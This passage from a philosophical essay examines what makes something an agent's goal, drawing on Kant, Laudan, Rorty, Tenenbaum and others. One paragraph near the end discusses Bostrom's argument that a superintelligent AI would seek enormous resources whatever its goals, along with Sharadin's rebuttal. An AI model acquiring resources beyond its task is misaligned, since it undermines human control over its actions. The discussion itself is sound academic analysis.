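Cíntora's other argument is unaffected by the theory of the second best. He says that a lifelong struggle for a valuable ideal can give people lasting self-respect, which they need for a good life, and that the idealist is "searching for a good life, and not merely looking for success". If so, the idealist has a further end that is possible, and striving for the impossible is a means to it. One might object that self-respect comes only to people who care about justice for its own sake, not as a kind of therapy. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, provides an answer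 by distinguishing the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. He may have cultivated his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but that doesn't mean he still writes for the sake of the job. Someone could likewise take up an ideal for the sake of self-respect and then come to care about the ideal itself.

If someone works for perfect justice but is convinced that it will never exist, I think an observer should record her goal as what she believes her work may bring about, such as less injustice than there is now. Perfect justice is then something she wishes for, and she may use it to judge which of two situations is worse. This doesn't give her the weakened target that Cíntora warned about, because she can want less injustice, however little is left, without settling on an amount she would accept.

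### Happiness in Kant

Even an end that is clearly possible may be too vague to reason from. Happiness is the most famous example. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says we can safely assume that every human being aims at it. If the concept were definite, he thinks, advice about happiness would work like instructions in geometry. To divide a line in half by a reliable method, I must draw two arcs from its endpoints. If I know this and fully want the line divided, I also want to draw the arcs. Kant argues that happiness doesn't work this way, and his argument has two steps that are easy to confuse.

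Kant argues first that nobody can say definitely and consistently what he really wants when he wants to be happy. We learn what pleases us bit by bit from experience, but the idea of happiness is of a whole, the greatest possible well-being now and at every future time. Wealth, for example, may bring worry and envy. Knowledge may only give a person a clearer view of evils he can't avoid, or give him new needs. A long life may be a long misery, and poor health has often kept people from excesses that good health would have allowed.

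Kant's second step is that only an omniscient being could determine with certainty what would make someone truly happy, because the consequences of any choice go on without end. So no particular action is rationally required for the sake of happiness. We have only counsels, such as diet, thrift, politeness and restraint, which experience shows to promote well-being on average. Kant concludes that happiness is "an ideal not of reason but of imagination".

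The steps are different. Suppose an oracle knows every consequence of everything I might do, and I ask her whether I would be happier as a monk or as a war reporter. She can describe every day of both lives, including how I would feel. But if one life is calm and the other thrilling, and I have never decided how much either matters to me, these facts may not settle which life is happier, because I haven't worked out what I want. Conversely, if I decide that by happiness I mean the greatest number of pleasant hours, I have said what I want, but without the oracle I still can't tell which career would provide it.

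Only the problem about what I want concerns whether the end is definite. The problem about consequences concerns our knowledge of means, and it is less serious than Kant makes it sound. He was looking for commands that hold without exception, but a practical syllogism doesn't need them. The counsel to drink less can serve as its means-end premise. Kant's own examples of counsels show how people reason from happiness to action every day.

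Kant says that everyone has happiness as an end and denies only that reason can command the means to it, so he should not be cited for the view that happiness is too vague to be a goal. He also makes both problems worse by taking happiness to be maximum well-being over a whole life. Someone who just wants to be happier than she was last year doesn't need a complete account of well-being or the ability to foresee the endless future.

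### Making a vague end definite

In "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), Aurel Kolnai rejected Aristotle's picture of the doctor who deliberates only about means. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that Aristotle himself meant something broader. The Greek phrase translated as "means" refers to whatever is towards the end, which can include what the end consists in. On this account, much practical thinking is specification, which is deciding what would count as achieving an end we first described only vaguely. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, and as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to looking for means.

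Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives an example from French public transport. In the 1970s and 1980s, government bodies and the company Matra put about half a billion francs into a system called Aramis. A passenger would sit down in a small vehicle, enter a destination, and read the paper until he got there, without stops or changes. If a commuter says we should build it, Millgram's reply is "build what?" Nobody could yet ask a supplier to bid for a part, because nobody had decided what Aramis was. The designers had to decide this, and they couldn't do it just by looking for causes of something already described.

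The same thing happens on a smaller scale. Schmidtz points out that we can't act on the end of getting some exercise until we choose a particular form. A two-mile run is a way of getting exercise, not a cause of it. He may compare the run with riding his stationary bicycle by asking which is easier on his knees, which takes less time, and whether the bicycle will disturb the neighbours. If none of this decides the matter, he can just pick one.

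Wiggins notes that a person may want an interesting holiday without knowing what would count as one. Suppose a woman has a week off in May and £900 to spend, and wants a good holiday. She might reason from there to buying a ticket as follows.

1. She starts with "a good holiday". Nothing follows about which ticket to buy.
2. She remembers that last year she visited four cities in a week and came home exhausted. This time, she decides, the holiday has to be restful, so she will stay in one place.
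3. She imagines a week on a beach and expects to be bored by Tuesday. She wants something to do every day, and she likes walking.
4. She looks up prices. A week in the Lake District would cost £650 and a week in Madeira £800, but it rains a lot in the Lake District. She realises that she would mind walking in the rain, and that she would rather pay the extra £150.
5. Her end is now a week of walking from one base, somewhere warm and fairly dry, for no more than £900. The Saturday flight to Madeira would get her there, so she books it.

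Only the last step has the same form as going to Hereford to buy a Jersey cow. When she decides that the holiday must be restful, she is working out what a good holiday would be for her this year, not finding something that would cause one. When she looks up prices and rainfall, she is collecting facts about means, but they lead her to discover something about her end. So an observer shouldn't expect people to finish specifying an end before they start looking for means.

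She also still has the vague end of a good holiday after she has booked. If the trip goes exactly as planned and she hates it, she will say that a week of walking turned out not to be a good holiday, rather than that she got what she wanted. This bears on the dispute about giving a friend dinner, where it was unclear whether we could describe an end so fully that we would never need to consider its point again. In the holiday case, we can describe the end fully enough to buy a ticket, but the description is still open to correction.

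### What makes a specification correct?

If nothing could make one specification better than another, specifying an end would be no different from picking something at random and calling it the end. Richardson imagines an opponent with a related doubt, who grants that we can deliberate about ends but denies that changing them in this way can be rational. The doubt also matters for judging goals, because if any trip could count as the woman's specification of a good holiday, the claim that she wanted a good holiday would fit whatever she booked.

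No formula will remove the doubt. Garver, in a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, quotes Richardson as saying that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own". Richardson instead judges a specification by how well it fits with the rest of what the agent cares about. The trip to Madeira fits her budget, her liking for walking and her need for rest, while a tour of six capitals would fit at most her budget.

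But several specifications may fit equally well. Cíntora describes two sixteenth-century astronomers who value the same things in a theory, but one gives more weight to simplicity and the other to agreement with the rest of science. The first prefers Copernicus's system, and the second prefers the earth-centred one because it agrees with Aristotle's physics. Cíntora thinks there is no rational way to decide between such rankings. If he is right, two people could both specify "a good theory" coherently and reach opposite results.

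Experience can sometimes show us that our ends need revising when coherence can't. In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Millgram argues that learning what the objects of our desires are like can show that they are incompatible, and that rationality then requires us to revise our desires. He also discusses attending to pleasure as a way of finding out what is worth wanting for its own sake. Someone who wants both solitude and company from a holiday may learn, on the third day in a remote cottage, that she can't have the solitude she imagined without missing her friends, which is a fact about her ends that she could have got wrong.

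This is less than a general standard of correctness, and it comes too late for decisions that we make only once. But to judge whether someone has a goal, we need to know only that some specifications of it would be wrong, not which one is best. The woman in the example would say, before anyone booked it, that a week of filling in tax forms at a motorway hotel would not be a good holiday for her. Similar problems arise for rules. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* describes how widely medical ethics has adopted specification as a response to indeterminate principles. There too, a principle can guide a doctor if it clearly excludes some treatments, even when it doesn't select one.

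### Ends that stay open

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, argues that an end never has to become completely definite before someone can act on it, though the holiday example may suggest otherwise. He defines an indeterminate end as one whose relevant aspects are not all fixed in advance. For example, when he is writing a book, he may not have settled how good or how long it needs to be, or when he must finish. He thinks that if we look at our lives, we will find only indeterminate ends.

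His main example is baking a cake. After whipping the eggs, he stops to listen to the radio, which he can't hear over the mixer. If he listens for too long, the eggs will turn to mush and there will be no cake. But he hasn't decided exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready, so there seems to be no exact moment at which one more millisecond of radio would ruin it. At every moment he may prefer to listen a little longer, and if he always acts on this preference, he won't bake the cake.

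Tenenbaum concludes that he is rationally permitted to turn the radio off even while he would prefer to keep listening, and rationally required to do so at some point, though not at any particular one. He acts rationally if he stops after a clearly acceptable amount of radio, while he still clearly has enough time to make an acceptable cake. He can therefore be irrational over the whole afternoon without being irrational at any single moment in it.

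In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post on the same theory, Tenenbaum uses a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn to answer the objection that there must be a best moment to stop, even if we can't find it. A woman wears a device that gives her electric shocks, and a scientist pays her $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting. She can never turn it down. She can barely tell each setting from the next, so it always seems worth going up, but at the highest settings she would gladly return all the money to be rid of the pain.

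Decision theory says that a rational agent chooses whatever has the greatest expected value by her own preferences, which implies that there is a last setting at which she may stop. Tenenbaum finds this implausible. Suppose back pain had already put her at exactly the pain level of that setting, and somebody made her a one-time offer of $100,000 to test a cosmetic that would make the pain imperceptibly worse. He thinks it would be reasonable to accept. In the original case, by contrast, she faces a series of choices, and together they threaten her end of living without much pain.

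A decision theorist could insist that imperceptible differences in pain still count, and that at some level even the single offer is a bad bargain. We don't have to settle this to judge whether someone has a goal. Tenenbaum admits in a footnote that there may be an exact last moment for turning off the radio that he has no way of knowing. Even if there is, he can't use it in his reasoning. He is still trying to bake a cake, and he manages to do so without knowing that moment.

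The example also weakens Cíntora's case for aiming at ideals. The baker can't say in advance exactly how good a cake has to be either, but that doesn't mean he is aiming at a perfect one. He can tell that some cakes are clearly good enough and others clearly aren't. Tenenbaum holds that when we pursue several indeterminate ends together, the idea of having enough of each often guides us. Some ideals, perhaps including self-knowledge, may be different because no amount is clearly enough, but this would need a separate argument.

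If Tenenbaum is right, observers have to be patient. Someone who sees a man listening to the radio in his kitchen has hardly any evidence about whether he is baking. The man's refusal to help a friend move house because he has a cake to make is better evidence, and so is the state of the kitchen by the evening. But the same reasoning can be used as an excuse. A man who has been "writing a novel" for ten years can truthfully say of each day that one day makes no difference. If he has written a few chapters in all that time, he has pursued the end badly, and if he has written nothing and never tried to, there is little reason to think he has pursued it at all.

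### An open end or an empty phrase

Schmidtz's example of Kate shows that an agent can have an end while knowing very little about it. As a teenager, Kate has no idea what she wants to do with her life, but she wants to settle on a career. Schmidtz calls this a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. Becoming a surgeon is not yet her goal, but settling on a career is, because there are ordinary means to it. She can talk to people about their jobs, spend a week in a hospital, or take a course to see whether she likes it.

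A judge can begin by asking what would count as failing. Kate would have failed to settle on a career if she were still drifting at forty, and the woman who wanted a good holiday would have rejected the motorway hotel. The head of a company might say that its goal is excellence. At another company that might be the start of a real plan, but if the head of this one can't think of any result that would fall short of excellence, then no action could serve the end better than any other.

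The timing of the answers also matters. Suppose he says in January that excellence means fewer faulty products, and in December, when there are more of them, that it means bold experiments. He has changed his account to suit a result he already had. People do revise their ends as they learn, as the woman did when she looked up the rainfall, but she did so before she booked, and for a reason that affected what she booked. His change would have been a specification like hers if he had announced in March that experiments mattered more than faults, and had then moved money from inspection to research.

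A judge should look for this kind of effect on conduct even when the agent's words are clear. Someone who is still specifying an end usually takes steps to do so, such as comparing examples, asking for advice or trying things out, and the results affect what she does next. Kate, for example, faints in the operating theatre and looks into law instead. If a person repeats the same phrase for years but never acts differently because of what he learns about it, a precise dictionary definition of the phrase wouldn't make it his goal.

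Being unable to define an end is much weaker evidence against having it. Cíntora says that we can pursue a goal like sleepwalkers, and gives the example of someone who thinks he wants sex, then discovers that he was longing for something more, which he can't express. Cíntora adds that people can approach an ideal by ruling out what it is not. The person in his example may be unable to answer any question about what he is looking for, but he leaves one relationship and stays in another. If his refusals follow a pattern, a friend may be able to tell what he wants before he can.

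## Can we tell which means achieve the end?

An end can lead to an action only through a means-end premise, so the agent must have some idea which actions would further it. Several philosophers also hold that a state can't be a goal unless someone could recognise that it had come about, and some of them conclude that nobody can aim at the truth. This requirement is too strong, because people often know what would further an end without being able to find out whether they have achieved it.

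### Guidance, progress and recognition

Suppose I want to reach Geneva by tonight. I know which train to take, I can tell from the stations I pass that I am getting closer, and I will recognise Geneva when I arrive. Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, uses this journey to illustrate a theory of goal-setting from management science. Paraphrased, the theory distinguishes guidance (knowing which way to go), progress (knowing how far one has got) and recognition (knowing whether one has arrived).

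On an ordinary train journey, I can tell which train to take, whether I am getting closer and whether I have arrived, but it is possible to know some of these things without the others. A burglar who has one guess at the four-digit code of a safe will know at once whether he has opened it, but every code has the same 1 in 10,000 chance, so he has no reason to enter one rather than another. Someone who buys twenty raffle tickets instead of one improves her chances and will know if she wins, but nothing that happens before the draw shows that she is getting closer to the prize.

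A government may want to cut a pollutant to a level far below what any instrument can measure. Olsson gives this as an example of a goal whose achievement nobody could confirm. The government may still know that closing the factories that emit the pollutant would help and that repainting them wouldn't.

Recognising success is still useful because it makes trial and error possible. If the burglar has all night, he can enter 0000, then 0001, and so on until the door opens. The government can't do this, so it has to rely on what chemists have learned about the pollutant at higher concentrations, which instruments can detect. An agent who can't recognise success can therefore still learn which means work, but has to do so without trial and error.

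### Laudan's utopian goals

Laudan thought that rules of scientific method have the form "if you want A, do X". But anyone could then defend any method by choosing a suitable A. Cíntora imagines a creationist who thinks the central aim of science is to find theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. Given that aim, it makes sense to search geology for claims that conflict with Genesis and reject them. Laudan therefore needed grounds for rejecting some aims. In *Science and Values* (1984), he proposed that it is rational to adopt a goal only if we have reason to believe that we can achieve it. He called goals that fail this condition utopian and distinguished three kinds.

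| Kind of goal | What is wrong with it | Laudan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrably utopian | logic or the laws of nature rule it out | infallible knowledge |
| Semantically utopian | its advocates can't say clearly what it is | simplicity, elegance |
| Epistemically utopian | its advocates can't tell when they have achieved it | truth |

Demonstrably utopian goals are impossible to achieve, and semantically utopian goals are too indefinite. Laudan may have been too quick to class simplicity as semantically utopian. Iranzo (1995), in *Epistemic Values in Science*, points out that a simple theory may be one with fewer kinds of entity, fewer basic principles or easier mathematics. A scientist who says which of these she wants has a definite goal, even if her colleagues use "simplicity" to mean something else.

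Epistemically utopian goals can be both possible and clear, so they raise a new problem. Laudan describes someone who wants to build up a body of true theories and can define truth, but has no idea how to determine whether any theory is true. He says such a goal "cannot be rationally propounded", however desirable it is.

Laudan doesn't distinguish guidance from recognition here. He thinks adopting a goal whose achievement we couldn't recognise is as unreasonable as adopting one that no action we can think of would promote. If I can't think of any action that would promote a goal, I can't reason from it to anything. But I may still know what would promote a goal whose achievement I couldn't recognise, as the government does with its pollutant.

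In one passage Laudan is more careful, and objects only to goals for which we can detect neither achievement nor progress. But Cíntora complains that Laudan never explains what counts as a "criterion" for detecting either. The criterion might have to be infallible or accepted by all scientists, or it might only have to be a fallible sign that we are getting closer. Hardly any goal could have an infallible criterion. If a fallible sign of progress is enough, truth may be an acceptable goal.

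Philosophers also dispute whether Laudan was entitled to his condition. He wanted to settle questions about scientific aims by studying science empirically. The philosopher Harvey Siegel objected that empirical study may show an aim is utopian, but not that people ought to give it up. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, replies on Laudan's behalf that scientists criticise one another's aims as unrealisable, so someone studying science can find this norm in their practice. She adds that the norm might then change as the practice changes, which Laudan would not have liked.

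An observer judging whether something is a goal doesn't need to decide whether it is rational, because an irrational goal is still a goal. Squaring the circle, for example, was a goal for Hobbes.

### Can anyone aim at the truth?

The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Richard Rorty went further than Laudan and denied that truth is a goal. Davidson wrote that truth is "neither a visible target, nor recognizable when achieved". He said that true beliefs don't carry a mark that distinguishes them from false ones, like the date in the corner of a photograph. In *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?*, first published in 1995, Rorty (2010) argued that the difference between truth and justification makes no difference to what we should do. We can resolve a specific doubt about one of our beliefs only by asking whether the belief is adequately justified. Rorty also denied that we might get closer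 to truth.

Jay Rosenberg developed these remarks into a full argument in *Thinking about Knowing* (2002), and in doing so he came very close to stating the practical-syllogism test. To set a goal, he says, is typically to supply the first premise of a practical syllogism: we shall achieve E; the only or best means to E is M; so we shall adopt M. Chrisman (2010), in *The Aim of Belief and the Goal of Truth*, sets out the requirement that Rosenberg draws from this. E is a genuine goal only if there is a reasonable way to evaluate how well our methods achieve it. (Rosenberg's insistence on the only or best means would exclude the man who eats tripe when a pill would do, but his argument about truth doesn't depend on it.)

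Rosenberg then presents a dilemma. If by truth we mean how things are, whatever anyone believes, then I can only check one way of forming beliefs against another, never against the bare facts. Chrisman illustrates this with two television channels. If I doubt a propaganda channel, I can compare it with an independent one and find it unreliable. But this assumes that the independent channel is reliable, and if I had started by trusting the propaganda channel, I might have reached the opposite verdict. I could go and watch the events myself, but then I would be relying on my eyes.

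If calling a belief true is instead just endorsing it, then I count each of my present beliefs as true, and nothing could show me that I had failed to reach the truth. Rosenberg argues that on either understanding we can't evaluate our methods as means to truth, and that truth therefore isn't a goal.

Jeremy Fantl objected in a review that he has the goal that his children should thrive after his death, though he will never be able to confirm that they do. Chrisman thinks this misses Rosenberg's point. We understand that checking on the children would mean waiting long enough and then seeing how they are, even though Fantl won't be there to do it. But according to Rosenberg, it is unclear what checking for truth would involve.

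If that is the requirement, particular truths seem to meet it. Someone can check whether it is true that there are Jerseys at Hereford today by going there and looking. Rosenberg would say that looking is a fallible method, but the woman who wants to own a Jersey has only fallible methods too. The dealer may have sold her a cross-breed with forged papers, and she can't compare her belief that she owns a Jersey with the bare facts. If a genuine goal requires infallible checks, then owning a Jersey isn't one, and nor is anything else that people try to bring about in the world. If fallible checks are good enough for her, they should be good enough for someone who only wants to find out whether the cow is a Jersey.

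Rorty argues that someone who seeks truth will do exactly what someone who seeks justification does. This argument is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on a demand for infallible checks. The pragmatist C. S. Peirce had similarly argued that inquiry aims only at settled belief, since we are satisfied once we firmly believe something, whether or not it is true.

Olsson answers both with an example. A woman has the only device that can show whether the air contains too much of a certain pollutant, but it is sometimes wrong. She might aim to use the device and get the right answer, or merely to use it. Afterwards she couldn't tell which of these goals she had achieved. Olsson thinks that getting the right answer may still be the more rational goal, because it is more inspiring and will make her try harder.

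Which goal a woman finds more inspiring depends on her temperament. But whatever her temperament, if a more reliable device came on the market, she would have a reason to buy it if she wanted the right answer, and not if she only wanted to use her present device.

The same thing can happen with truth and justification. Suppose a historian believes that a certain king died of poison, and she has found a box of letters that might show that he didn't. She could read the letters, or she could burn them and take a drug that makes her forget the box. Suppose also that either way she will end up with a belief she can justify to herself and her colleagues. She thinks that belief has a 0.95 chance of being true if she reads the letters and a 0.60 chance if she burns them. If she wants the truth, she should read them, but if all she wants is a belief she can justify, burning them works just as well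 and saves her an evening.

Once she had taken the drug, she wouldn't know that anything was missing, but she has to choose before she takes it, when she can see the difference. Guidance depends on what an agent can tell before acting, yet Rorty infers a lack of guidance from her inability to recognize the difference afterward.

Rorty could reply that she wouldn't be justified *now* in burning the letters. This is surely right, but it is hard to explain why without mentioning that the letters might show she is wrong.

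Chrisman suggests a different way of keeping truth as an aim even if Rosenberg is right. A car ought to start when the driver turns the key, which is a requirement only on what state the car should be in. A mechanic, by contrast, is required to act, by doing what is necessary to make the car start. Beliefs, like the car, might be subject to the standard of truth even if nobody pursued truth as the end of a practical syllogism. So a state that fails the practical-syllogism test may still be a standard for judging something, though not a goal.

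### The climber in the clouds

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Karl Popper compared truth to a mountain peak that is nearly always in cloud. A climber may not know when he has reached it, because he may be unable to distinguish the main summit from a subsidiary peak. But he can often tell that he hasn't reached it, for example when an overhanging wall turns him back.

Popper's climber has no sure way of recognising the summit, but he can tell that going up is a better way to reach it than sitting down. The slope he is on may lead only to the subsidiary peak, but a means only has to improve his chances. An observer who saw him climb, turn back at the wall and try another ridge would have good evidence that he was making for the top.

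The comparison with a climber is less helpful for deciding whether an inquirer can tell that she is getting closer to her end. A climber can feel which way is up, or carry an altimeter. An inquirer might instead use Cíntora's method of ruling out what the end is not. A person can try to become wise by giving up one kind of foolishness after another, and scientists can look for the truth by eliminating errors.

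Ruling out possibilities works well when there are only a few. If a detective knows that exactly one of five equally likely suspects is guilty, clearing one raises the probability for each of the others from 0.20 to 0.25. The method works less well when the possibilities are endless. A physicist who refutes one theory may still have infinitely many left, and the refutation alone doesn't make any particular one of them likely.

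She might say instead that her new theory, though probably false, is closer to the truth than the old one. Popper tried to define this closeness by comparing the true and false consequences of theories, but in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller each showed that, on his definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Laudan wanted a clear account of approximate truth and a reason to think that approximately true theories will predict successfully. Past theories make this connection look doubtful. Scientists once considered the caloric theory successful, for example, though it treated heat as a fluid that does not exist.

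Iranzo replies that besides checking whether a theory's predictions succeed, scientists can ask whether it predicts things nobody expected and whether it explains phenomena it wasn't designed to explain, as atomic theory did with heat. He also points out that Laudan's own proposal, that science aims at solving problems, has the same difficulty, because nobody has an exact way to count problems or to weigh an important one against several trivial ones.

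This dispute about how to measure progress in science is unresolved, but the physicist only needs to think that testing her theory is more likely to lead to the truth than not testing it.

### A condition in terms of probability

The examples so far suggest that an end E can guide an agent's choice only if she thinks that what she does makes some difference to whether E comes about. Let P(E | a) be the probability she assigns to E coming about if she does a. The condition is then that P(E | a) ≠ P(E | b) for at least two actions a and b open to her.

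Suppose a gardener wants it to rain on Saturday, but thinks the chance is 0.30 whatever she does. She may hope for rain, but a practical syllogism that starts from that end can't conclude in an action. If she wanted her beans to survive, the syllogism could conclude in watering them, since that would raise their chance of survival.

Suppose a dying man wants his granddaughter to finish school. He thinks she has a 0.70 chance of finishing if he leaves his money in a trust for her fees, and a 0.10 chance if he leaves it to her father, who gambles. He will never see the result, so he can't recognise success or observe any progress. But he has an excellent reason to set up the trust, and it would be absurd to say that her education couldn't be his goal.

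In other cases, an agent can't give a single number for the chance that a means will work. Suppose a head teacher is choosing between two untested reading schemes for a struggling class. The chance that the class will catch up is between 0.1 and 0.6 with one scheme, and between 0.2 and 0.5 with the other.

| | Lowest estimate | Middle | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
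| Scheme B | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Scheme B looks better on the lowest estimates, and scheme A on the highest. A cautious head teacher might choose B and a hopeful one A, but the end, having the class catch up, gives no reason to prefer either scheme.

Two schemes can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose the chance of success under each scheme depends on how many parents help at home, which nobody knows, but is always 0.1 higher under the first scheme than under the second. Their ranges might be 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.5, which overlap, but the first scheme is better for any number of parents. So a head teacher who can't say how likely success is may still know which scheme to choose.

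The probabilities have to be the agent's own, because a goal attribution describes what the agent is trying to achieve. Chrisman considers someone who prays and goes to church because she wants to get into heaven. He assumes for the sake of argument that nobody could ever find out whether anyone had got in. Under Rosenberg's requirement, getting into heaven then isn't a genuine goal. Chrisman thinks Rosenberg would reply that the desire for heaven is a motive, which moves her to act, whereas a goal must also provide a reason that validates the action. But an observer can say what she hopes to achieve by praying without deciding whether prayer works.

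This leniency lets an observer make any behaviour fit any goal by crediting the agent with a strange enough belief. A man who eats tripe might be trying to prevent an earthquake, if he thinks that eating tripe prevents earthquakes. So the observer needs some evidence of the man's beliefs besides the behaviour being explained.

The probability must also be the chance that E would come about *if* the agent did a, not how strongly doing a would suggest that E is already the case. People who run upstairs tend to have healthy hearts, partly because people with heart disease avoid the stairs. If a man runs upstairs this morning, this is some evidence that his heart was healthy when he woke up, but it isn't a means to having woken up with a healthy heart.

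On this reading, the condition also excludes the two odd means that troubled Hughes and colleagues. The probability that one plus one equals two is 1 whatever anyone does, so firing a pistol can't be a means to it. Nor is flicking a light switch thirty times, until sunrise, a means to the sun's being up at seven o'clock, since the number of flicks makes no difference to that. (If someone wants to be busy until sunrise, thirty flicks really are a means to that.)

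### What it is to promote a goal

Philosophers who write about reasons for action have a similar problem. Most of them think I have an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of my goals, and many think an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely. But they have to say what baseline that likelihood is compared with. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* shows that several natural answers fail.

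One answer is that a means must make the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job and will get it as long as they do nothing. Doing nothing is the way for Artie to get the job, but it can't make getting the job more likely than doing nothing does.

Another answer compares doing the action with not doing it. Suppose Artie will get the job if they write to either the department chair or the dean, and will write to the dean if they don't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then guarantees success but makes no difference to Artie's chances.

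Perhaps, then, the action must make the goal more likely than it was just before. Artie has the job and now wants tenure, a permanent post. The chance of tenure depends on how often Artie publishes.

| Artie's plan | Chance that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if so |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish now and then | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before Artie decides, the chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.91. If Artie decides to publish now and then, the chance falls to 0.75. On this account the decision counts against Artie's getting tenure, even though it makes tenure much more likely than never publishing would.

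Sharadin's solution is to compare actions. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal G exactly when P(G | φ) > P(G | ψ). For example, publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure if the alternative is never publishing, but not if the alternative is publishing regularly.

This fits the condition for guidance almost exactly, since P(E | a) differs between two available actions if and only if doing one rather than the other would promote E. However, Sharadin is asking what reasons there are. He says I have no instrumental reason to put up an umbrella that is full of holes. But if I put it up without knowing about the holes, I am still trying to stay dry.

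Sharadin uses his account against an argument by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire enormous resources, almost whatever its final goals were. Sharadin replies that this depends on the alternative. Acquiring enormous resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but an agent will rarely have to choose between only those two options. A reason to acquire enormous resources rather than moderate ones would be more worrying, but Sharadin denies that doing so promotes most goals. If he wants to buy a stick of gum, for example, a million dollars is no more useful than one.

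This last claim is open to doubt, because the price of gum may have gone up, or the buyer may drop the dollar on the way. If a million dollars makes success even slightly more likely, Sharadin's own definition implies that having the million promotes the goal. Sharadin argues in a companion paper that such reasons would probably be very weak, and this may be the better answer. The condition for guidance has the same limitation, since it can show that an end bears on a choice but not how much the end matters to the agent.

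It also needs an amendment for ends that come in degrees. Olsson mentions a Swedish transport policy whose long-run goal is that no one dies or is seriously injured in traffic. Suppose a lower speed limit would reduce expected traffic deaths from 300 to 240 a year. The chance of a year with no deaths is practically zero with either limit, so the probability of fully achieving the goal gives no reason to prefer the lower one. But the lower limit would bring the country closer to the goal. Sharadin describes an account of promotion on which an action can promote a goal by making the world fit it better. An agent who wants to count every grain of sand on a beach is better off having counted 99% of them than 50%. For ends like these, we should compare how much of the end the agent expects each action to achieve.

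### Bringing about the best consequences

According to objective consequentialism, the right action is always the one whose actual consequences would be best. Many people say they want to do as much good as they can, which raises the question of whether "the best consequences" could be the end they reason from.

Frances Howard-Snyder argued against objective consequentialism in 1997 with the example of a chess game against Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion. Some series of moves would presumably beat him, and a beginner is physically able to make each of them. But she can't beat Karpov, because she doesn't know which moves they are. Howard-Snyder thinks we likewise can't bring about the best consequences, because we don't know which actions would produce them, and so it can't be true that we ought to.

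The beginner can arguably beat her opponent in one sense, since nothing stops her from making the winning moves. That may help the objective consequentialist, but it doesn't help her choose a move, because apart from a few obvious blunders, every move looks equally hopeless to her. She would certainly recognise a win, since the rules of chess define checkmate, but she has almost no idea how to get one. The dying man has the opposite problem, since he knows what to do but will never find out whether it worked. So being able to recognise success is neither necessary nor sufficient for guidance.

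A chess player can find better moves by taking lessons, or by cheating with a chess computer. Nobody can look up the best consequences in this way. James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) illustrates the difficulty with a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Lenman asks us to suppose that Hitler is one of her distant descendants. Ordinary actions can also affect who meets whom and when they conceive children, and those children will affect others for as long as there are people. The effects we can foresee are therefore likely to be a tiny part of the total.

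Hilary Greaves gave a partial reply in "Cluelessness" (2016). When I help an old woman across the road, my action may have enormous unforeseen effects, but I have no reason to think they are more likely to be good than bad. Greaves argues that I may then treat the possibilities as balanced and decide based on the effects I can foresee.

Suppose, for example, that helping the woman does 1 unit of foreseeable good, and that its unforeseen effects are equally likely to make things 1,000 units better or 1,000 units worse than if I had walked on. The total difference is then either +1,001 or −999. The expected difference is 0.5 × 1,001 − 0.5 × 999 = 1, so I should help her.

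But the chance that helping her is the better action is exactly 0.5. If my end is simply to bring about the better outcome, I have no more reason to help her than to walk on. If my end is to do as much good as possible, which can be achieved to different degrees, I have a reason to help. The phrase "bring about the best consequences" can express either end.

Lenman questioned whether ignorance alone entitles us to treat hidden effects as balanced, and he thought the foreseeable good would be a very weak reason when so much else was at stake. Greaves herself thinks this kind of answer works only in simple cases. A donor considering paying for mosquito nets has definite reasons to expect large indirect effects. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, for instance, and there are arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad. These considerations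 don't cancel out just because she can't weigh them. The donor's estimates are more like the head teacher's overlapping ranges, and the end of doing the most good may not favour either nets or another charity.

An observer shouldn't infer that the donor lacks this end. It may still guide other choices, such as whether to spend a month studying the evidence, if she believes that would help. But the observer shouldn't use it to explain a choice between charities if the donor can't say which would do more good. If she chose the nets, a better explanation may be that she wanted to prevent deaths from malaria. She knows how to do that, and that goal favours nets over a donation to an opera house, for example.

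### Ends that trying prevents

Sometimes an agent knows what would bring about an end but can't achieve that end by aiming at it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses states that are essentially by-products, which come about only as a side effect of actions people take for some other purpose. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and a man who tries hard to be spontaneous seems stiff.

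A by-product can satisfy the condition for guidance and still be hard to achieve on purpose. The man may correctly think that people who chat without worrying about the impression they make are more likely to be spontaneous. But if he chats in order to be spontaneous, he will be watching himself to see whether it is working. For such ends we need to know both P(E | a) and the probability of E if the agent does a *for the sake of E*. For most ends the two probabilities are the same. A man who eats tripe to get Vitamin X gets as much of it as one who eats tripe because he likes it.

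Sleep is the easier case, because it has indirect means. According to Chrisman, Rosenberg would probably class falling asleep with digesting dinner, as something we do but can't decide to do. If so, falling asleep can't be the action that concludes a practical syllogism, but it can still be the end that the syllogism starts from, and the action can be taking a warm bath or reading a dull book. Reading the book in order to sleep doesn't usually stop it from working, provided the reader gets absorbed or bored enough to stop checking whether she is sleepy.

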